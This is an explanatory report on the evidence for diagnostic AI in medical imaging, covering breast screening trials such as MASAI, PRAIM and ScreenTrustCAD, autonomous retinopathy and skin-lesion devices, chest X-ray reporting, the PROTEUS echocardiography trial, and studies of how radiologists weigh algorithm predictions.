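Meanwhile, the government plans to spend £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, Digital Health reported on 11 June in *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). According to *AI rollout targets faster lung cancer diagnosis*, two government departments and NHS England, which runs the service, made the announcement jointly, and half of the trusts already had the tools.

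The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls AI tools a virtual "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. NHS England's *North East and Yorkshire region marks launch of National Cancer Plan* (2026) reports that clinicians at six trusts in West Yorkshire receive images annotated by Annalise.ai software to support their decisions. This is concurrent reading, despite the word "second", unless the software withholds the annotations until the clinician has made a first assessment.

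That position is compatible with LungIMPACT, whose investigators advise hospitals to leave worklist prioritisation out of chest X-ray deployments like the one they studied. But the trial doesn't support the roll-out, because the device's marks were available in both groups. Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS* reports the government's basis for promising faster diagnosis. The government claims that, on early data, radiologists using the tool analyse X-rays in an average of four days instead of eight, and that more than four million patients have already had a faster diagnosis or all-clear.

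Four days is a much bigger saving than LungIMPACT's 13 hours, and it might be enough to matter where the backlog is worst, but it is still a saving in reporting time. To know whether patients with cancer are diagnosed sooner, trusts would have to compare their patients' dates of CT and diagnosis with those at hospitals without the software, and by 2029 every hospital in England should have it.

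## Can the algorithm replace one of the readers, or all of them?

Reordering a worklist can shorten waits, but it saves no labour because a clinician still reads every case. To save labour, a hospital has to remove a human reading, and it then misses any findings that only that reading would have caught. There may be very few of these if another radiologist still looks at the image, but if only the device is left, they include everything a person would have seen that the device misses.

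Accuracy figures don't measure everything that is lost when an algorithm replaces a radiologist. A radiologist also compares the image with earlier ones, considers a lump the patient has reported, and sometimes notices a disease the device was not trained to find.

### Why breast screening came first

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Swedish screening finds about 5 per 1,000, so the second reading adds less than a tenth of the cancers while doubling the work. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and removing one reading saves them a lot of work while a person still sees every image.

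Screening also suits a trial. The reader has one decision to make, whether to recall the woman for more tests, and the programme already has a procedure for disagreements. Cancer registries later show which cancers the readers missed. A cancer that appears after a normal screening result and before the next round is called an interval cancer. Some of these grew too fast for any reader to catch, but in retrospective studies 20% to 30% already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so programmes count them to judge how well screening works.

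*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of 13 publications, sorts the designs into three types. The device can act as a second, independent reader, determine how many people read each examination, or only annotate the image. The largest Swedish trial used the device both to annotate images and to determine the number of readers.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of a machine-learning device in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, the device, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

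In the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. This is a form of rule-out, because low-scoring examinations get one human reader instead of the usual two, though the investigators call it triage. Two radiologists also read the examinations of 342 women that the software failed to analyse.

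Readers could see the risk score from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor. For scores of 8 and above, the device also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid the marks until the radiologist had read the images without them and switched them on. Radiologists therefore used the score for concurrent reading and the marks for second reading. The riskiest 1% carried an extra flag, and readers were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

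Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew an examination was low-risk, and to look harder at high-risk examinations.

Hernström and colleagues report the screening results. The follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026), gives the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years.

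| | With the device | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the group using the algorithm did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. Consensus meetings, where two radiologists settle difficult cases, were about equally common in both groups, so the work did not simply move there.

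The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with the device and 262 out of 355 without it. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet 65 more were found in the group with the device. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later, or would never have caused the woman any trouble.

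Finding a cancer one screening round earlier is useful, unless the cancer would never have caused harm, in which case the woman is treated needlessly. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of in-situ cancer (cancer still confined to the milk ducts). But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. The next round should help settle whether the extra cancers were harmless, because if the device mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the women screened with it.

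### What a non-inferiority result establishes

The investigators planned MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. At the control group's rate, that is about one extra cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The method passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that limit.

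The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its limit of 1.20. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces press material from the *Lancet*, presents the difference as a 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the difference as non-significant. There were 43 cancers of aggressive subtypes with the device and 59 without, but Gommers and colleagues report those figures only descriptively, and the same caution applies to them.

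The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the gain was in invasive cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancers was 90.7% with the device and 91.8% without it.

MASAI also tested a combination of changes. Removing the second reader may have led to some missed cancers, while the marks and scores helped the remaining reader find more. The trial can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that a hospital would get the same result if it dropped a reader and hid the marks. It also doesn't show an effect on deaths, because two years is too short to detect one.

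The setting was also narrow. Sixteen mostly experienced radiologists at one unit in Malmö did all the reading, on images from one make of mammography machine, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. The software has changed since. In a retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older). An update can therefore change which women get two readers, but may not help find the cancers that radiologists miss.

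### Keeping both readers, with a label and a warning

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), kept both human readers. It followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination independently, and a consensus conference considered any that at least one of them found suspicious.

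The device, from the Berlin company Vara, labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% but did not flag them at first. If a radiologist then judged one of these unsuspicious, the device showed a warning with the location of the finding and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. Because it interrupts a reader only after a disagreement, it takes little time and can't influence the first look.

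The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway.

With the device, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. This difference is less certain than the one in MASAI because the examinations were not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each case, and could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the normal-labelled cases in the viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan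 and reweight the data to correct for this. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction more than doubled the difference. The direction of the difference makes sense, and the result held up in several checks, but the size of the benefit depends on a statistical model. At least one author is affiliated with Vara.

Diagnoses of in-situ cancer rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, a much larger proportional increase than for invasive cancer, which rose from 4.8 to 5.2. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it is too early to know how many of the in-situ diagnoses helped the women.

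### Replacing one reader outright

ScreenTrustCAD, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, used the device as an independent reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and Insight MMG, a device from the South Korean company Lunit, read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Each reading was made without access to the other two. If any reading was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the examination, with access to the device's output, and decided whether to recall the woman.

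Since every woman had all three readings, the investigators could work out what would have happened under different combinations of readers:

| Who does the first reading | Sent for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the device | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The device alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the device | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

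One radiologist with the device found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. The table also shows that the device's errors and the radiologists' errors only partly overlapped. The device found 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, and at least one radiologist found 23 that the device had passed.

The number of discussions rose by 21%. For every 100,000 women, the hospital would do 100,000 fewer readings and hold 1,562 more discussions, which is still a large reduction in work. The increase might be larger in other programmes. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports a simulation on 275,900 stored examinations, in which the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% and the workload fell by between 30% and 45%.

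It also matters which reader the device replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports that the second readers in one screening population were more experienced and performed better than the first, so replacing them with the device was expected to reduce the number of cancers found. A programme that always gives the second reading to its senior staff would do better to replace the first reader.

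The recall figures for the new combinations may be too low. When only the device had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong with it, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the flag. If only one radiologist, or none, had read the mammogram before the discussion, they would lack that reassurance and might recall more women. They might also confirm more of the cancers that the device had found.

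ScreenTrustCAD can't show which combination of readers leads to fewer interval cancers, because each woman's result came from all three readings together. The investigators had set the device's threshold on older images so that one radiologist with the device would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but the gain in practice was about twice that. This error favoured the women, but it shows that a threshold set on stored images may perform differently in the clinic.

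| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the first reading | One or two, by risk score | Two | One, plus the device |
| Basis of comparison | Randomised groups | Radiologists' own choice, reweighted | All readings on the same women |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 28.0 and 29.3 |
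| First readings saved | Almost half | None | Half |
| Interval cancers compared | Yes | Not yet | Not possible |

MASAI has the strongest evidence, and its design best suits a programme that needs to save labour. A programme with enough radiologists could use PRAIM's safety net to find more cancers without removing a reader. Replacing one reader, as in ScreenTrustCAD, is simpler to explain but relies heavily on the discussion afterwards to filter out the device's false alarms.

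### Leaving mammograms unread

All three studies kept at least one person looking at every image, but their data give some idea of what would happen if programmes let the algorithm read images alone.

Among the first 39,996 women screened with the device in MASAI, 30,464 had a risk score of 1 to 7. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the whole group, six of them in these lower-scoring women, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. If nobody had read those examinations, the programme would have missed 2.5% of the cancers and avoided about two-thirds of the readings that radiologists still did with the device in use.

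The PRAIM results support the same conclusion. In the group with the device, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the device had labelled normal, and 20 of them, about one in 95, had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a programme in which nobody reads the mammograms that the device labels normal. Compared with standard reading, it recalled 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers, close to the 17.6% increase with both radiologists in place.

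These estimates count only the misses that a person noticed. If the device and the radiologists both overlook a cancer, it shows up later as an interval cancer or not at all. The label may also have made radiologists less alert. In PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists reading without the device found 25 cancers in 107,164 normal-labelled examinations, nearly twice the rate in the group with the device. The groups differed in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that unprompted readers would have found more than the 20 cancers. A programme that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would have to keep checking a sample of them to measure its miss rate.

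### Newer results and the EDITH trial

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports figures from routine use in Denmark. After the national programme introduced the device, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens, and reading work fell by a third. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the programme could have contributed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce device-supported screening.

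The UK is running a larger trial, EDITH, which has no results yet. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 660,000 women will take part, and the investigators will randomise clinic days to one of three arms.

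On some days two people read each mammogram, as now, and on others the device replaces the second reader. In the third arm, the device reads each mammogram first. Low-risk mammograms then go to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and the readers can see the device's result. A very high score always leads to arbitration. Mammograms that the device can't read, for example because of breast implants, go to two people in every arm.

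EDITH will be the first randomised comparison of both designs with standard reading. It uses several manufacturers' devices, one at each centre, which addresses a weakness of MASAI. To count as better, an arm has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more than two extra women per 1,000.

The result for interval cancers will matter particularly in Britain, which invites women every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a cancer that the readers miss has longer to grow before the next mammogram. The main analysis is due at the end of the four-year trial, and the results for interval cancers will come later. Hospitals that want to change how they read mammograms before about 2030 will therefore have to rely mainly on the Swedish evidence.

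### Reading without a clinician: eyes

Autonomous reading has gone furthest in diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. People with diabetes need regular photographs of the retina, and most of these show nothing that needs treatment.

In 2018, the FDA authorised the first autonomous device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, then called IDx-DR, for adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs. If the device finds more than mild disease, or the photographs remain too poor to analyse, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, nobody checks it and the patient returns in a year. In the trial that supported the authorisation, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the device had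 a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease.

That would be a poor result for an emergency scan, but retinopathy usually worsens slowly, and another photograph a year later gives a second chance to catch it if the patient comes back. Many patients never have the examination. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an autonomous examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of the control group. A device that misses some disease may still find far more than specialists would, because many patients never see one. ACCESS was a small, six-month trial at one centre, and it did not measure effects on patients' sight.

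Other services keep more human checking. In one that Zhang and colleagues describe, the device reads first, and specialists review the eyes it grades as positive or can't grade. Sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity 98.2%, and about 4% of cases were ungradable. No specialist reviews the negative cases, so the device handles those autonomously. In a national programme covering 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, the device issued referrals immediately and retina specialists checked its readings afterwards. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease. Checking afterwards gives patients an immediate answer that a specialist can still correct, but it saves no specialist time.

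### Skin lesions

In the NHS, GPs refer patients with suspected skin cancer to an urgent pathway, and most of these patients turn out not to have it. A device called DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs that staff take through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. It sorts lesions into those that need a dermatologist and those that look benign. A patient with a benign result may then leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist.

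NICE assessed DERM in 2025 under its procedure for promising technologies with incomplete evidence. It allowed the NHS to use the device for three years for adults on the urgent pathway, on condition that services collect the missing evidence. One gap was evidence of DERM's accuracy on black and brown skin, where skin cancer is rarer and can look different. Because few cases come from patients with these skin tones, DERM could do badly for them and still seem accurate overall.

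Staff can't properly photograph some lesions, such as those under a nail or beneath hair, so a clinician has to assess them instead of the device. For the remaining lesions, some services have had a dermatologist review every one that the device classified as benign before discharging the patient, while others have accepted the result without this review.

A device's miss rate is harder to establish for melanoma than in breast screening. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a wrong discharge comes to light only when the patient seeks care again for a growing cancer, perhaps at another hospital. Claims about how reliably a device rules out melanoma often rest on its negative predictive value, which can be high even for a poor device when few of the lesions are melanomas. A service that discharges patients based on the device's output needs to link its records to the cancer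 registry before it can report how many melanomas it has missed.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Chest X-rays are harder to automate because a normal report has to exclude dozens of conditions. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. A radiologist reads the others, including any it cannot confidently classify as normal. British government guidance on medical radiation rules out reporting without a radiologist.

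Plesner, Müller and colleagues estimated the effect in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), using stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software sent 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, missing 10 out of 1,100. Missing so few meant it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have spared radiologists from reading 7.8% of all the X-rays. The reduction would be larger among GP patients, more of whom have normal X-rays. Nobody acted on the software's reports in this study, so it shows only what might have happened.

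The LungIMPACT trial shows the risk of using an ordinary detection device this way. Its device marked nothing on the X-rays of 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer, about one in ten. If the hospitals had left every unmarked X-ray unread, nobody would have looked at these. However, some of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray, and the hospitals were using the device only for triage. With a lower threshold, the device would have missed fewer cancers but left more X-rays for people to read.

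### For and against removing the clinician

The most practical argument for removing clinicians is that there are too few of them. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people in low-income countries and 76.2 in high-income ones. Even in Britain, more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to the president of the Royal College of Radiologists in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. Where nobody is available to read the image, the alternative to the device is a long wait or no reading.

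Rajpurkar and Topol's argument against concurrent reading, that a person who sees the output can make the result worse, also supports replacing readers. The "normal" labels in PRAIM may have had that effect. A second reader also adds false alarms to those of the first. In ScreenTrustCAD, the device alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, and the hospital would have recalled 47% fewer women. However, two radiologists still discussed every mammogram that the device flagged, so the figures support removing people from the first reading but not letting a device recall women by itself. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores, and an automatic recall would have brought in the rest.

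Human readers can pick up problems that the device was not designed to detect, which is a reason not to remove them. Radiologists in MASAI recalled five women who turned out to have lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The investigators left these women out of the analysis because the trial was about breast cancer, so a device unable to detect lymphoma would have scored just as well. Another 169 women in the device group came back because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. Dembrower and colleagues therefore want any device that reads alone to take account of symptoms, previous cancer and earlier mammograms.

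A hospital could send every woman who reports a symptom to a human reader, but it can't do this for images with unexpected findings, because no one knows which images contain them until someone has looked. Unexpected findings are less likely in a photograph of the retina or a mole than in a chest X-ray, which shows the heart, the bones and part of the abdomen as well as the lungs, so the problem matters more for some examinations than others.

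The remaining objection is accountability. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the hospital can ask who read the image and why they judged it normal, but when an algorithm working alone misses one, the hospital has a score and a threshold that somebody chose months earlier. The law on who is liable is also unsettled. Lång and colleagues kept the final decision with radiologists partly for this reason. In the press material that ecancer reproduces, Gommers says the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

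## Does a clinician who sees the output diagnose better?

If a clinician still reads every case, showing them the device's output is worthwhile only if it makes their readings better or faster. Clinicians improve somewhat on average when they see the output, but in some experiments they were still less accurate than the device alone.

### The average effect

Doctors are clearly better at diagnosing fractures with a device. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of 20 datasets, found that doctors reading alone had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94%. With a device, sensitivity rose by 13 percentage points and specificity by 2. In cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. Clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without a device and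 79% with one, and their specificity was 82% without and 87% with, but the gain in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

A rise in sensitivity is less impressive if readers achieve it by calling more cases positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* describes a trial by Devlin and colleagues in which 23 dentists looked for decay on the same 24 X-rays. Sensitivity was higher with prompts from a device than without them (76% versus 44%), but specificity was lower (85% versus 96%). In a second trial, by Mertens and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with no significant loss of specificity, but the dentists chose invasive treatment more often.

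The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without a device. Only 36 of them also reported how the device performed alone. In the other 31, readers can't tell whether clinicians using the device were more or less accurate than the device by itself.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* does report all three. In this disease, which affects children, one part of the bowel slides into the next. On abdominal X-rays, the device alone had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7%. Three radiologists averaged 49.7% and 77.1% without it, and 47.6% and 93.0% with it. With the device, they raised many fewer false alarms but found no more of the sick children, although the device alone detected far more than they did. This is close to what the "both positive" rule would produce. The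 radiologists seem to have dropped their own suspicions when the device's output was negative, but not to have accepted its positive outputs when they had seen nothing themselves. Much of the gain in specificity came from one radiologist, whose specificity without the device was 55%.

### Polyps in the bowel

In breast screening, the MASAI trial did not separate the effect of showing the output from the effect of removing a reader. Colonoscopy trials isolate the first effect better, because one doctor does the examination with or without the device. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The device analyses the video in real time and marks anything that looks like a polyp. Investigators usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

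*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises two randomised trials. Repici and colleagues studied 685 patients and found a detection rate of 54.8% with the device and 40.4% without it. Wang and colleagues studied 1,058 patients and found rates of 29.1% with the device and 20.3% without it.

The task probably explains much of this success. A doctor who misses a polyp has often not noticed it at all, so a mark on the screen helps by drawing attention to it. The doctor can check the mark quickly by steering the camera towards the spot, and rarely has to weigh the device's output against a conflicting judgement already made.

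The extra adenomas were mostly smaller than 10 mm, and small adenomas are the least likely to become cancer. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer. The doctors could tell whether the device was on, and may have searched more carefully when it was.

### The PROTEUS trial

PROTEUS measured an outcome further along the pathway. It tested a device for stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart at rest and then under exercise or a drug. If part of the heart wall moves less well under stress, a coronary artery is probably narrowed, and the clinician may refer the patient for invasive angiography. In that procedure, a doctor passes a catheter to the heart's arteries and injects dye to show any narrowing.

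The device, EchoGo Pro from the Oxford company Ultromics, rates a scan as high or low risk for severe coronary disease. It had performed well on stored scans. *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography* reports a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 92.7% on 154 scans, and a 10% gain in sensitivity for clinicians who used it. *Machine learning in cardiac stress test interpretation* attributes the same sensitivity and specificity to cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly set aside part of their own data for testing. If that is right, the figures are weaker evidence of how the device would perform at a new hospital.

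Between November 2021 and June 2023, the investigators randomised 2,341 patients at 20 NHS hospitals. Clinicians interpreted half of the scans as usual and received the device's report for the other half. The main outcome was whether they referred the right patients for angiography. A referral counted as correct if angiography found severe disease, and a decision not to refer counted as a miss if the patient had an acute coronary event, such as a heart attack, within six months. The counts come from Medical Dialogues' *AI for heart scans may benefit decision making for less-experienced clinicians*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

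| | Usual interpretation | With the device's report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 36 | 49 |
| Correct referrals | 27 | 34 |
| Missed patients | 22 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 64% |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 75% | 69% |

The investigators compared the groups by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a test or reader separates ill from healthy patients. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.63 with the report and 0.55 without it. PROTEUS was a non-inferiority trial, and the investigators had decided to accept an AUC up to 0.05 worse with the report. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 worse to 0.39 better, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The result is inconclusive because it is compatible with both serious harm and a large benefit.

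The main reason is that so few patients needed angiography. Ross Upton, who presented the trial, told the conference publisher Medicom that the investigators had expected clinicians to refer 15% of patients, but clinicians referred only 8%. The counts in the table give a rate under 4%. Upton founded and runs the company that makes the device, according to Ultromics' *PROTEUS*. His explanation accounts for the wide interval, but a larger trial could have removed the apparent benefit as easily as confirmed it.

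Upton also highlighted hospitals that perform few of these scans, where the AUC was 0.58 with the report and 0.33 without it. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero. An AUC of 0.33 is also worse than guessing, which suggests that a few patients determined the result.

The report also had little scope to change decisions. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, analysed 854 patients from the group with the device. The software rejected 222 scans (26%) for poor image quality, while clinicians abandoned or could not settle 10. Where both reached a result, they agreed on 512 of 625 scans. In 77 of the 113 disagreements, the clinician had found a problem and the device had rated the patient low risk. The opposite happened in the other 36, so the report could have raised a new suspicion in about 4% of patients.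 The true number may be higher if some clinicians had already revised their interpretation after seeing the report.

Disagreement was more common among patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease, whom a wrong answer could harm most. Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about diagnostic software in general. They said they would keep to their own judgement if the software contradicted it, and look for more evidence, such as another test or a colleague's opinion. They mostly attributed disagreement to the software's lack of information about the patient's history.

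More therefore had to happen before the device in PROTEUS could change a patient's care than in the colonoscopy trials, where a mark on a polyp can lead to its removal within minutes. The PROTEUS device had to accept the scan and give a result that differed from the clinician's judgment, and the clinician then had to change a referral. Even a perfect reading would have missed some patients, because a heart attack can start at a narrowing too mild to show up under stress.

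### How radiologists combine the output with their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested directly what clinicians do with a prediction. They posted the first version in July 2023, and the latest is from August 2026. One of the four authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, also wrote an editorial with Topol that argues against concurrent reading.

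In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The investigators varied whether the radiologists saw an algorithm's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments reached 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked. When the radiologists saw the predictions, their estimates moved closer to the algorithm's by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm didn't have, did make them more accurate.

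The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions improved diagnosis when the algorithm was confident that a disease was absent and worsened it when the algorithm was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates. It uses odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, and takes logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence add up:

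revised log-odds = b × (evidence from the algorithm) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The evidence from the algorithm is the logarithm of how many times more likely its score is in ill patients than in healthy ones. An ideal reader would give this evidence and their own assessment a weight of 1 each, counting only what the algorithm adds to what they already know. The radiologists underweighted the algorithm's evidence, giving it a weight of about 0.26, and gave their own assessment about 0.88. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

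Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, the radiologist puts the probability for this patient at 20%, and the algorithm displays 40%. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six. A radiologist who treated the score as new evidence and gave it full weight would therefore move from 20% to 60%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to 32%. But if both have reacted to the same faint shadow, the radiologist's 20% already takes that shadow into account. The correct estimate may even be below 20%, because the algorithm would usually give a real abnormality a higher score.

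This matches what the radiologists did. They raised their estimates when they saw scores between 20% and 60%, while a correct calculation would on average have lowered them. Counting the same shadow twice can make decisions worse, whereas underweighting alone would only waste useful information.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given the errors the radiologists made. The best arrangement left most cases to either the algorithm or the radiologist alone, and seldom showed a radiologist the algorithm's prediction. For lung opacities, radiologists took part in about half the cases if a missed diagnosis was judged harmful enough. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would have paired them with the algorithm far more often, so better training might change this result.

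The experiment scored answers against expert opinion about the image, so an algorithm or a radiologist who saw something the experts missed would have been marked wrong. The radiologists studied 50 example predictions beforehand, but the experiment was too short to show what they might learn over months of use. The algorithm also gave its output as a probability, such as 40%, and a box around a rib fracture may help in a way that a number does not.

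### Which clinicians benefit

Yu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Agarwal's, analysed 140 of the radiologists in *Nature Medicine* in March 2024. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that the predictions helped some and hurt others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4. Without the predictions, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change some radiologists' rank among their colleagues.

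Neither years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging, earlier experience with such tools nor unaided accuracy predicted which radiologists would benefit. A study can easily find, by mistake, that weak readers gain the most, because a radiologist who does badly on one set of cases partly through bad luck will usually do better on the next set, with or without help. Yu and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring unaided accuracy on some patients and the benefit on others. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but spurious relationship appeared.

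In the fracture studies, two groups of junior doctors gained 26 points in sensitivity, twice the average. This is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who studied working radiologists, half of whom had more than six years of experience. A few more years may matter little in that group, but someone still learning to read X-rays has much more to gain from a mark on the right bone. A hospital could therefore expect trainees to benefit more, though seniority alone is not a good reason to withhold the output from senior radiologists.

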